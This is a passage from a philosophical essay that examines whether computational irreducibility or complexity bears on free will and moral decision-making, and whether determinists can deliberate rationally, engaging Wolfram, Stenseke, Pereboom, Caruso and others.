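In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram also tries to explain the feeling of freedom by the lack of shortcuts for predicting some processes. He calls a process computationally irreducible if essentially the only way to work out its result is to carry it out step by step.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps according to a fixed rule. Some are easy to predict. Suppose a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step, and otherwise turns white. If we start with one black cell, then after 1,024 steps exactly two cells are black, each 1,024 places from the start. The same pattern holds for every power of two, so we can describe this row without computing the 1,023 rows before it. Other rules are just as short but produce rows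 so irregular that Wolfram could find no formula for them and had to run the rules step by step.

Wolfram strongly suspects that human brains are like the irregular automata, in that their parts follow definite laws but nobody can work out their behaviour from those laws without doing all the computation in between. He argues that this is the origin of the apparent freedom of the will, since in practice we mostly call a system free when we can't readily predict it. His claim about brains is a conjecture, and habits such as Lloyd's lunch order show that at least some human behaviour can be predicted without the full computation.

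Even if Wolfram is right about brains, a decision can seem free without being free. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) quotes this objection from the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who called Wolfram's account "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". The objection is a good one, because if unpredictability were enough for freedom, an irregular cellular automaton would be free, although each of its cells just follows a rule. A person would also become less free as her friends got to know her better.

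Wolfram Science's *Responsibility [and free will]*, a note to the same book, goes beyond apparent freedom to responsibility. It argues that if the processes in our brains are irreducible, we can reasonably regard them as responsible for our actions, and since they are intrinsic to us, we can treat ourselves as responsible too. But if we are responsible because the processes are intrinsic to us, they don't also need to be irreducible. When a nurse's decisions come from her own concern for patients, they are no less hers if that concern makes them easy to predict.

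Irreducibility helps the argument about norms in a more modest way. It would explain why an agent in a determined world often can't calculate in advance what she will do, and so has to decide. But it may also make norms harder to choose because, according to the same note, it can make the consequences of a law impossible to foresee.

### John the cook

Krumm and Müller wanted a computational idea that bears on whether agents really are free. They begin with John, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose scientists scan John and his apartment perfectly one evening, and lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what will happen. The next day John makes the omelette, and the computer's output matches. The scientists might be tempted to tell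 him that his thoughts that morning had no effect, because the data from the night before was enough to produce the same result.

Krumm and Müller reply that what matters is whether the computer could have reached the right answer without reproducing John's thoughts and feelings in some form, not whether it finished before breakfast. If every successful simulation has to contain a counterpart of his memory of his wife, then the computer has run a second copy of the processes that make him who he is rather than bypassing him. Under their definition of computational sourcehood, a process is the source of its own behaviour if, typically, nothing can reproduce that behaviour without going through a copy of the process's successive states. This requirement applies to any method, however slow, whereas irreducibility concerns how quickly we can get the answer.

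They conjecture that many processes have this property, but have not managed to state the conjecture precisely. The difficulty is to say when one machine contains a copy of another. A natural proposal is that some simple rule lets us read the states of the copied machine off the states of the machine that copies it. Krumm and Müller found two problems with this:

- **A clock.** Consider a machine that only counts its own steps. A reading rule could take the count, say 500, and itself run any other program for 500 steps. By this standard the clock contains a copy of every program, although the reading rule does all the work. Requiring the rule to be fast does not exclude this trick.
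- **An encrypted simulation.** Consider a machine that does simulate another step by step, but encrypts every part of the simulated memory that it isn't using at that moment. The copy is there, but no simple rule can read it.

So simple rules for identifying copies can produce both false positives and false negatives. Krumm and Müller now suggest that the reading rule should preserve structure, so that similar states of the original correspond to similar states of the copy. They have not found a satisfactory definition of "similar", and the conjecture remains unsettled.

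Even if it were proved, there would be a simpler and better answer to the scientists. They are wrong that John's thoughts had no effect, because he would have cooked something else if he hadn't thought of his wife. This is true whatever is in the safe. Krumm and Müller say that John "may rightly be worried" if simulations can typically predict him by completely unrelated means. But, as with the chess program, a prediction reached by other means doesn't show that the original process had no effect. Lloyd still chose his lunch, even though his wife predicted his order from his habits.

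### Attempts to prove more

Two recent papers claim closer connections between agency and unpredictability. In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims to prove that every autonomous system gives rise to undecidable questions about its future behaviour. Azadi defines an autonomous agent as a system whose internal states don't depend only on its immediate input, whose internal logic can produce actions that outside stimuli don't fully predetermine, and which can both sense and change its environment.

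A heating controller with a timer meets all three conditions. It keeps track of the time, switches the heating off at ten whatever the temperature, and both measures and changes the warmth of the room. Yet it has only a few internal states, and its manufacturer can list everything it will do in response to any series of temperatures. The theorem must therefore be wrong as stated. Azadi argues in the proof that we can define the agent's internal logic so that it imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. But the definition of autonomy requires only that an agent have some internal logic, and the undecidability comes entirely from adding logic this powerful. Azadi's first theorem also assumes an agent that aims to achieve arbitrary goals, which is a much stronger condition, but the undecidability theorem doesn't include it.

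Azadi's definition of irreducibility has a different problem, which is that it confuses the length of a program with the time it takes to run. Under the definition, a process is irreducible only if the shortest program that produces its output from its input has about as many bits as the process has steps. But the process's own program already produces that output, and its length stays the same however long it runs. If that program is 1,000 bits long and takes a billion steps, the shortest program can't be much longer than 1,000 bits. So a process whose running time keeps growing with its input can't satisfy the definition, although these are the processes Azadi wants to describe.

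In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) calls an agent "substantive" only if, among other things, the complete state of the world before the act does not force the act. This definition excludes every agent in a determined world. Clech says it does so even if predicting the agent would take an impractically long time, since "an expensive determination is still a determination". The paper therefore can't show that determined agents are unpredictable.

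For agents who do qualify, Clech concludes that no efficient algorithm predicts exactly what they will do in every case. The argument relies on three premises:

1. A substantive act is the first event to single out one of the available options, so nobody involved in the situation has an exact prediction beforehand.
2. Adding a device that records a prediction without influencing the agent can't change whether her act is substantive.
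3. Anyone could, in principle, install any efficient prediction algorithm as a device of this kind.

If an efficient and exact algorithm existed, we could install it (premise 3). Her act would then no longer be the first event to single out an option, so it would not be substantive (premise 1). But installing the algorithm can't change whether her act is substantive (premise 2), so no such algorithm exists. The conclusion follows, but the argument depends almost entirely on its premises, and Clech accepts that a critic could reject the second or third. By adding premises about records that allow completed choices to be checked quickly, Clech also derives P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Clech does not claim to have shown that human beings meet these conditions.

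The first premise is also hard to accept as an account of what matters in choosing. Clech counts anyone who exchanges information with the decision maker as part of the situation. If Lloyd's wife knew what he would order, his order was not a substantive act, because she was at the table with him and so part of the situation. If she had stayed at home and known nothing about lunch, the same order, after the same long study of the menu, might have been substantive.

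## How hard is it to work out which act is best?

Lloyd's wife could predict what he would order, but he couldn't learn from her prediction which dish was best. An agent who wants to do whatever has the best consequences has to forecast the consequences of each act and then find the best act. Either task can be too hard even when the other is easy. A gambler choosing between two bets may be unable to forecast the result of either. A manager who knows exactly what every possible timetable would achieve may have too many to look through.

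### Forecasting

Chaotic processes, like the motion of the billiard balls, follow strict rules but soon turn tiny differences into large ones. One of the simplest takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. The table below shows the results for two starting numbers that differ by a thousandth.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.022 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.043 |
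| Second number | 0.301 | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.258 | 0.719 | 0.620 |

While the gap is small, it doubles on average at each step. This follows from writing *x* as sin²(π*t*). One step turns this into 4 sin²(π*t*) cos²(π*t*), which equals sin²(2π*t*), so each step doubles *t*. In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left. Any whole number in front of the point can be dropped, because sin²(π*t*) is the same for *t* and *t* + 1. So if *t* starts as 0.1011, it becomes 0.011 after one step and 0.11 after two.

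Each step therefore uses up one binary digit of what the forecaster knew about the starting number. If she knew 50 binary digits, or about 15 decimal digits, she can forecast about 50 steps. To forecast 100, she would have to measure the starting number about a quadrillion times more precisely.

A faster computer would not help her, because she lacks data. Since *t* doubles at every step, a formula gives its value after any number of steps, so the process is not computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

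She can still know the odds. For almost every starting number, half the values in the long run are above 0.5, so she can sensibly accept a good bet on a step she can't forecast. Many useful forecasts don't need such precision. If the nurse reports the wrong dose, a doctor can examine the patient within the hour, and predicting this doesn't require measuring anything to fifteen decimal places. Chaos is a much bigger problem for forecasts of the distant future, and some philosophers think we are clueless about the consequences of our acts that far ahead.

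### Searching with a perfect forecaster

Suppose now that forecasting is no problem. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines an agent who can consult an oracle, a device that instantly and correctly gives the moral value of the results of anything she might do. All she has to do is ask enough questions to find the best option. Stenseke considers four versions of her problem, for an agent with *n* possible acts:

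- **C1.** She will do one act. She asks about each in turn, which takes *n* questions.
- **C2.** She will do one act, but the oracle reports several kinds of value separately, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and she adds them up. With *i* kinds of value, this takes *n* × *i* questions.
- **C3.** She will do one or two different acts. There are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 such plans, or *n*² if the order of the acts matters.
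- **C4.** She may do any number of different acts. Each act is either in the plan or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans, leaving out the empty one. If order matters there are far more.

With four acts, C4 gives 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 15 sets. If order matters, it gives 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 plans. Nobody would find this difficult, but the numbers soon grow:

| Possible acts | C1 | C3, any order | C3, order matters | C4, any order | C4, order matters |
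|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

She can't avoid this by asking about each act separately and adding up the answers, because acts can affect one another. Two drugs may each help a patient but be dangerous together. Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar. You may love pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes but hate them together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining them all at one a second would take 34 years.

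Speed helps less than we might expect, because every extra ingredient doubles the time. If you could imagine a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, which is a slip. It would take about 90 ingredients to reach that figure.)

This difficulty doesn't depend on determinism or on whether the agent can predict her own decision. She would have just as many plans to compare if the oracle reported averages over chancy outcomes. Even if she knew the consequences of every plan open to her, "choose the best plan" might not guide her action, because she would run out of time before she found the best one.

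### Arbitrary values and NP-hardness

The salad calculation assumes that the values are arbitrary, so knowing the values of some combinations doesn't help you predict the others. If you have tried every salad but one, the last could still be the best, so no method can guarantee finding the best salad without checking them all. This proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

NP-hardness is a different kind of difficulty. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of size 60, *n*³ is 216,000, whereas 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can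 check in polynomial time.

Suppose a doctor has a list of 60 treatments and a list of the pairs that interact dangerously, and wants to know whether some set of 20 treatments contains no dangerous pair. If a colleague suggests a set, the doctor can check it in minutes, but finding one may take far longer. The general version of this problem is NP-hard, which means that we can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method for solving it would therefore give us a fast method for every problem in NP.

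Stenseke also calls the salad problem NP-hard, because it resembles subset sum, a known NP-hard problem. But it's better to keep the two kinds of difficulty separate. If the input were a table listing the value of every salad, you could find the best one by reading through the table once. That takes time polynomial in the size of the input, because the table itself is enormous. The doctor's lists, by contrast, are short, so the answers must follow a pattern, and a clever method might exploit it.

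Subset sum shows how much a pattern can help. The problem is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. With 60 numbers, there are as many subsets as there were salads, but we don't need to try them all:

1. Split the list into two halves of 30 numbers.
2. Work out every possible sum within each half, which gives about a billion sums for each.
3. Sort the sums from the second half.
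4. For each sum from the first half, look up whether the second half contains the amount still needed to reach the target.

At a billion operations a second, this method takes minutes rather than 37 years. It works because we can calculate the sum of a whole set from the sums of its two parts, whereas we couldn't work out the taste of a salad from the tastes of its two halves. The method still takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is exponential, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

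### Is P different from NP?

NP-hard problems are intractable only if P differs from NP, the conjecture that Clech tried to derive from premises about agency. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that the question was still open on 28 November 2026, and that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they turned out to be the same, the proof might not provide a method fast enough to use. (An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but no use to a doctor.)

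Recent results have moved expert opinion only slightly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been 97% confident that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says his confidence fell to 95% after the disproof of a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, then rose to 96% after a proof that two algebraic counterparts of P and NP differ.

The exponential time hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The problem is to decide whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, where each condition has the form "this or that or the other". The hypothesis was that any method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that does better. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog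 Computational Complexity, points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for subset sum, because translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The improvement is also small. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many results that relied on the old hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithm doesn't contradict. So large NP-hard problems are still likely to be infeasible to solve in the worst case. But we should be wary of concluding that you have to try everything just because a problem is NP-hard.

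### Estimating the odds

Real agents have no oracle. At best they have probabilities, such as the chances of recovery with and without a doctor, and even those can be hard to work out.

A common tool for working out how likely an outcome is is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Each event has a table of how likely it is, given its direct causes. In Stenseke's example, a runaway trolley may hit five people or one, and the network has eight yes-or-no variables, such as whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls a lever. We could find the probability that the trolley heads for the five by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations in which it does, out of 2⁸ = 256. With 60 variables, there would be 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion.

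If the events form a chain, we can use a shortcut. Suppose a nurse is tired on 20% of shifts, and makes an error on 10% of those shifts but only 2% of the others. The overall chance of an error is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036. To work out the chance of whatever an error leads to, we need only this number and can ignore tiredness. Each link takes four multiplications, so a chain of 60 events takes fewer than 240.

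This shortcut can fail when the network's arrows are heavily interconnected. Exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and Stenseke cites a proof that approximation is too. We can avoid this difficulty by keeping the network simple, or in some cases by ruling out probabilities very close to 0. But a simplified network may leave out a cause that matters.

Planning gets harder still when the agent has to act before she has all the facts. Suppose a doctor can't observe an infection directly. She chooses one of three treatments each morning and sees a positive or negative test result each evening. A full ten-day plan has to include a treatment for every sequence of results she might have seen by each morning, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences. With three choices for each, there are 3¹⁰²³ possible plans, a number with 489 digits.

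Good algorithms don't list all these plans, but finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is still PSPACE-complete in general. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as any in NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, like Lloyd's general problem of predicting decisions.

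### Duties and virtues

This problem may seem to affect only people who judge acts by their results. Stenseke supports that view with a study by Lindner and colleagues, which found that checking whether a plan breaks any duties takes time proportional to the plan's length, while checking it by utilitarian standards is PSPACE-complete.

Stenseke replies that simple rules often leave the hard work to somebody else. Take the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you". If an agent tests each of 10 acts against her own 20 preferences, she needs only 200 checks. But under this test, a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the agent instead considers 20 preferences for each of 50 other people, she needs 10,000 checks. That is still easy for a computer, but she has to know what all those people want.

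Some theories base duties on what would benefit everyone if everyone complied. Game theorists study this through Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where nobody can do better by changing only her own. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, and so is finding one that comes close. It is easier to find an arrangement in which people follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. But finding the best such arrangement is NP-hard for most kinds of large game.

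These results count against duty-based theories only if each agent has to work out for herself why her duties are justified. A driver doesn't compute equilibria before stopping at a red light. But if the rule is bad, she won't find that out by following it.

Virtue ethics, which focuses on good character rather than on rules or results, raises problems about learning. A brave person may see at once what to do, but she needed experience to develop that ability. Learning theory gives an estimate of how much. Suppose she is choosing among *H* possible ways of telling courage from recklessness, one of which is right, and learns from examples typical of the situations she will face later. To keep her error rate at or below *e* with probability at least 1 − *d*, she needs about (1/*e*) × ln(*H*/*d*) examples. With 1,000 possibilities, a maximum error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of exceeding it,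 that is about 100 examples.

For some kinds of pattern, it is NP-hard to find one that fits past examples. The learner also has to start with some idea of which patterns are likely. If a forecaster has to predict three days of sun or rain, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every method of learning from earlier days will be wrong half the time on average. Similarly, moral experience is useful to the extent that new situations resemble old ones.

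### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible if P differs from NP, and the same reasoning would apply to any other agent with limited computing power. But *perfect* here means finding the exact answer in every possible case, which no human has ever done.

Stenseke also proposes that moral thinking and behaviour are subject to the limits of tractable computation, and calls this the Moral Tractability Thesis. "Tractable" here covers more than problems that can be solved in polynomial time. It also includes problems where the number of steps grows explosively only with a quantity that stays small. For example, a method that takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps for a list of *n* items is practical for 1,000 items if *k*, perhaps the number of items that conflict with others, is only 10, because it then needs about a million steps.

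The thesis is plausible as a claim about psychology. People make moral decisions, so they can do whatever computation they use in the time they have. A theory on which they calculate exact probabilities in arbitrary networks is probably wrong.

Stenseke also thinks the thesis gives us a standard for moral theories. A theory meant to guide action shouldn't require computations that its followers can't carry out. This standard is sensible, but tractability in the technical sense is a poor test of whether a theory meets it. Tractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger without limit, and nobody faces a problem of unlimited size. A nurse with four possible acts can compare all 15 sets by hand, although C4 is intractable in general. Solving a tractable problem may still take much too long for someone with ten seconds to decide. Whether a norm can guide someone's action depends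 on the size and pattern of their problem and how much time they have.

Stenseke suggests using the thesis to tell whether someone who acted badly lacked a resource, such as time or knowledge, or was at fault. But the fact that the general problem is NP-hard would not excuse someone whose own case was easy.

### How much does the difficulty matter?

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, then no polynomial-time method solves every case, but most of the cases people face may still be easy. The proofs don't establish how common the hard cases are. To find out, we would have to look at the decisions people actually make.

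Those decisions often have a helpful structure. Suppose the doctor's 60 treatments fall into 12 groups of five, and dangerous interactions occur only within a group. The doctor can find the largest safe set in each group separately and then combine them. Each group has 31 possible sets, so there are 372 to check instead of more than a billion billion. Simple rules often work by using this kind of structure, and they can go badly wrong without it, for example if a new drug interacts with treatments in every group.

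Another possibility is to settle for something close to the best. How well this works depends on the problem. If a charity has a fixed budget and a list of projects, each with a known cost and a separate benefit, choosing the best combination is NP-hard, but polynomial-time methods can guarantee at least 99% of the greatest possible benefit. For the doctor's problem, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a safe set even 1% as large as the largest one in every case.

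Stenseke objects that we would need to justify how close is close enough, and that this may vary from case to case. That's true, but an agent who insists on finding the exact best act also has to justify the time she spends looking, particularly if people are suffering in the meantime, so the problem isn't special to approximation.

Even with arbitrary values, she can ask the oracle about 459 plans chosen at random and have a 99% chance of finding one in the top 1%, because the chance that all 459 fall outside it is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.01. This works however many plans there are. But a plan in the top 1% may be worth much less than the best. If one plan in a million would save the patient and the rest would do nothing, hundreds of random guesses would almost certainly miss it, and she would do better to find out more about what is wrong with the patient.

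## Can someone deliberate rationally while believing the outcome is settled?

The nurse who wrote down the wrong dose may have no quick way to compute whether she will report it. But if she is a determinist, she believes the past has already settled whether she will. Some philosophers think this belief alone should stop her from deliberating. In their view, she can't consistently ask which of two things to do while believing that only one is possible, even if she has no idea which.

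### Must she believe that she can do both?

Richard Taylor, whose argument for fatalism concerned the naval commander, held a view of this kind, and so did Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, sets out their arguments and replies to them. Taylor argued that a person deciding what to do has to regard the decision as up to her, and that she couldn't do so if she believed it would result from earlier conditions outside her control. Van Inwagen argued that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows by doing so that she believes she can do either. This leads to the following argument:

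1. To deliberate between reporting and keeping quiet, the nurse must believe that she can do each.
2. If determinism is true, she can do only what she will in fact do.
3. So if she believes in determinism and accepts step 2, deliberating commits her to inconsistent beliefs.

Compatibilists reject step 2. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that a compatibilist could deliberate consistently even if compatibilism were false, because people can rationally hold false beliefs. The argument is therefore a problem only for people who think they never have real alternatives, as many hard determinists do.

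Ginet argues that deliberators must believe their choices are effective, and that determinism makes every choice ineffective. Kapitan replies that "ineffective" could mean two things. If it means that a choice makes no difference to what the person does, determinism doesn't make choices ineffective. If it means only that earlier events determined the choice, Ginet still has to show that deliberators must believe earlier events don't determine their choices.

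Step 1 is too strong as it stands. Chevarie-Cossette quotes Karen Nielsen's example of the climber Aron Ralston, whose hand was trapped under a boulder in Utah. After days of waiting for help, a person in his position might well doubt that she had the courage to cut off her own hand, but it would be irrational for her not to consider it. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* also argues that van Inwagen was wrong to think we can deliberate only about acts we believe possible. But the trapped climber thinks she might manage it, whereas a hard determinist thinks one of her two options is definitely impossible, so we still need to explain how the determinist can sensibly consider both.

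### Open as far as she can tell

Daniel Dennett, Kapitan, Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom have replied that the relevant possibility is epistemic: it depends on what the agent knows or believes. Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in a path. When a companion asks whether anything will cause him to choose one path over the other, the hiker says he isn't aware of any such thing, and that as far as he can tell the choice is up to him. A determinist can say this too. She believes something has settled which path she will take, but she doesn't believe of either path that something has ruled it out.

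Pereboom, who denies that people have the free will they would need to deserve blame, developed this reply in most detail. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, shares Pereboom's doubts about free will and defends the account. It has two conditions. The first is epistemic openness, which says that an agent can deliberate rationally among several distinct actions only if, for each of them:

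- she is neither certain that she will do it nor certain that she won't, and
- either (a) her doing it is consistent with everything that is settled for her in the present context, or (b) if it is inconsistent with something settled, she doesn't believe that it is.

A proposition is settled for her if she believes it and disregards any uncertainty she has about it.

The first clause rules out only certainty, so a nurse who is 95% sure that she will report the error can still deliberate about whether to. To illustrate (a), suppose she has to report in person and takes it as settled that her manager has already gone home. She isn't completely sure, but she ignores the doubt. Reporting tonight is then inconsistent with what she takes as settled, and if she realises this, she can't rationally deliberate about doing it.

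Clause (b) covers people who accept two facts but haven't noticed what follows from them. The nurse may take it as settled that her manager leaves at six and that her own shift ends at half past six, without noticing that she therefore can't report in person after her shift. Until she notices, she can rationally deliberate about whether to do so.

Believing in determinism violates neither clause. The nurse may take it as settled that the past and the laws of nature fix what she will do, but that belief is consistent both with her reporting and with her keeping quiet. It would be a problem only if she also had a description of the past detailed enough to imply which she will do, and she doesn't.

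### A room with two doors

Van Inwagen's example shows that openness isn't enough for rational deliberation. Someone is in a room with two doors. She believes one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. She isn't certain that she will leave by the left door or that she won't, and nothing she takes as settled rules out either door. Yet it seems she can't rationally deliberate about which door to leave by. She can deliberate about which door to try or, as Nelkin remarks, which handle to jiggle, but those are different questions.

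If determinism closes off all but one of our options, every choice may seem like this room. Pereboom's second condition, deliberative efficacy, is meant to explain the difference. An agent deliberating between two acts must believe of each that, under normal conditions, if her deliberation led her to judge it best, she would do it on the basis of that deliberation. Kapitan and Nelkin propose similar conditions. The table shows what would happen in the room and in the nurse's case.

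| Situation | If she judged the left door, or reporting, best | If she judged the right door, or silence, best |
|---|---|---|
| Room, left door locked | She would fail to leave | She would leave by the right door |
| Room, right door locked | She would leave by the left door | She would fail to leave |
| Nurse, and the past determines that she reports | She would report | She would keep quiet |
| Nurse, and the past determines that she keeps quiet | She would report | She would keep quiet |

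The person in the room doesn't know which of the first two rows she is in, but she knows that one of her judgements would lead to failure. The nurse's two rows are identical. The past determines which judgement the nurse will reach, but her act still depends on that judgement.

Being unable to compute the future therefore meets only one of the two conditions. The person in the room already knows too little to predict which door she will leave by, and she still can't deliberate about it, so Lloyd's theorems about predicting decisions wouldn't help her. The nurse can deliberate because she believes that her judgement affects what she does, which is close to the third step of the argument about norms. Openness doesn't even require that the future be hard to compute, because someone who could easily predict her own choice but hasn't done so can be just as uncertain as someone who couldn't.

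Chevarie-Cossette suggests a small correction to the efficacy condition. James, for example, is choosing between two streets on his way to work. He has no belief about whether either is blocked and just assumes they are clear. This seems rational, so it should be enough that he doesn't believe his decision would be futile.

### Caruso's morning

Caruso also has a much shorter argument. One morning Caruso deliberated about what to wear, considering the weather and who might be around that day, while believing that earlier conditions beyond anyone's control determined the choice. If Caruso rationally did both, then it is possible to rationally do both. The argument follows G. E. Moore, who claimed to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands. Both arguments assume we are more certain of the ordinary fact than of any philosophical argument against it.

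An opponent can reply that if nobody can rationally deliberate while believing in determinism, then Caruso didn't do so that morning. The opponent might say that Caruso doesn't really believe in determinism, but Caruso replies that this assumes the point in dispute. A better response is that Caruso deliberated, but not rationally, because the beliefs involved were inconsistent.

What happened that morning shows that determinists deliberate, but it can't settle whether they do so consistently, since people often fail to notice that their beliefs are inconsistent. We need the openness and efficacy conditions to explain how determinists can deliberate consistently. Kapitan concludes only that, because determinists deliberate, anyone who accuses them of inconsistency bears the burden of proof.

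### Betty and the neuroscientists

In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen describes someone who seems to meet both of Pereboom's conditions but can't rationally deliberate. Betty can press a left button to get $1,000, which would help with her debts, or a right button to give the money to the charity Oxfam. She believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to decide which button she will press, and that they will briefly make her either more selfish, so that she presses left, or less selfish, so that she presses right. She doesn't know which, but she believes they won't alter her judgement about what she has most reason to do.

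To show that Betty can't rationally deliberate, Cohen compares her with Alex, who is watching a billiards match on television. The next shot will pocket one of two balls, depending on which way the player strikes, and Alex knows that nobody watching at home can influence this. Alex can't rationally deliberate about which ball to allow into the pocket. Cohen concludes that nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to allow an event if she believes that somebody else's act will settle whether it happens and that she can't influence that act. Betty believes this about the neuroscientists and her button.

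Cohen then changes the story in stages. In the second case, Betty believes that neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life. In the third, she believes that her community's training determined how she reasons. In the fourth, she simply believes in determinism. Cohen sees no relevant difference between one case and the next, and concludes that a determinist can't rationally deliberate. The argument copies the structure of Pereboom's own argument that people in a deterministic world aren't morally responsible.

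Caruso agrees that the four cases are alike but draws the opposite conclusion, that Betty can rationally deliberate in all of them. Alex contributes nothing to the shot, whereas Betty's button goes down because she decides to press it. For Caruso, deliberation requires only that the causes of an action run through the agent and that the action result from her decision, while deserving blame requires more control. Cohen anticipated an exception for the agent's own decisions and called it ad hoc.

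The exception isn't ad hoc, but Caruso's requirement seems too weak. In Cohen's description, if the neuroscientists make Betty more selfish, she will press left even if she judges that Oxfam should get the money. If they make her less selfish, she will press right regardless of her judgement. Her decision causes the button to go down, but her judgement about which button is best doesn't affect which button she presses. This makes her much more like the person in the room than like the nurse.

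Betty meets the efficacy condition only because it includes the phrase "under normal conditions", and she doesn't think her conditions are normal. That phrase allows for weakness of will. For example, a millionaire can sensibly deliberate about how much to give to charity while suspecting that she will give less than she should. Pereboom has suggested instead requiring the agent to believe that she *might* do what she judged best under the actual conditions. But the person in the room meets that requirement too, since for all she knows she might leave by whichever door she judged best. It would be better to require the agent to believe that her judgement at least affects how likely she is to do each act. The millionaire and the nurse can believe this, but Betty can't.

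If this is right, the four cases are not alike. Betty's judgement makes no difference to which button she presses in the first case, whereas people's judgements often affect what they do in an ordinary deterministic world. Cohen could stipulate that her judgement makes no difference in the fourth case either, but then that case would no longer represent ordinary determinism.

### What explains the difference?

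Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, regards Pereboom's defence as the most sophisticated of its kind, but objects that it doesn't explain the difference between cases where deliberation would be irrational and cases where Pereboom thinks it appropriate. The nurse's act depends on her judgement, which seems to explain the difference, but an incompatibilist could reply that, if determinism is true, she will only ever reach one of the two judgements. It is not obvious why she should care what would follow from the other.

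Kapitan gives the example of Nadia, who is choosing among 32 flavours of ice cream. An astrologer has convinced her that it is already determined that she won't choose one particular flavour, but she doesn't know which. Kapitan thinks it would be unreasonable to conclude that she has to go without ice cream, since she still has to think about the flavours to make a good choice.

This seems right if she won't choose the flavour because she will find another more tempting. It would be different if a spell were going to paralyse her whenever she settled on that flavour, because the spell, like the locked door, would stop her however good her reasons were. An ordinary determined choice comes about through her reasons, even if there are only two flavours.

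Another of Chevarie-Cossette's objections concerns decisions. It would be odd to announce, "I shall swim this afternoon, though I can't." Skye thinks she never has real alternatives, so when she is choosing between a run and a swim, she believes that she can't do one of them. When she decides to run, it takes her a moment to conclude that she will, and until then she has decided to do something she thinks she may be unable to do. The problem lasts longer if she promises to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects that she won't, because she must then also suspect that she can't.

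Skye could say that she "can" visit her mother in the sense that she would if she decided to. Chevarie-Cossette replies that people often could have done otherwise in this sense, so Skye was wrong to think they never have alternatives. Using one sense of "can" for planning and another for freedom would be ad hoc.

But this distinction seems reasonable. If a friend asks whether Skye can come to dinner, he wants to know whether anything would stop her if she decided to come, and describing the state of the early universe wouldn't help him. Chevarie-Cossette leaves open whether "can" means "would if she decided to". If that is all it means, the nurse can do both, even in a deterministic world. If "can" has a single, stronger meaning, the objection would still apply to a nurse who thinks she never has real alternatives, but not to one who thinks determinism leaves her some.

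### Certain but undecided

Pereboom's openness condition rules out certainty, and another of Kapitan's examples seems to support this. Nadia would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but she dislikes the taste and it gives her a horrible rash. She is sure she won't choose it, so she doesn't deliberate about it.

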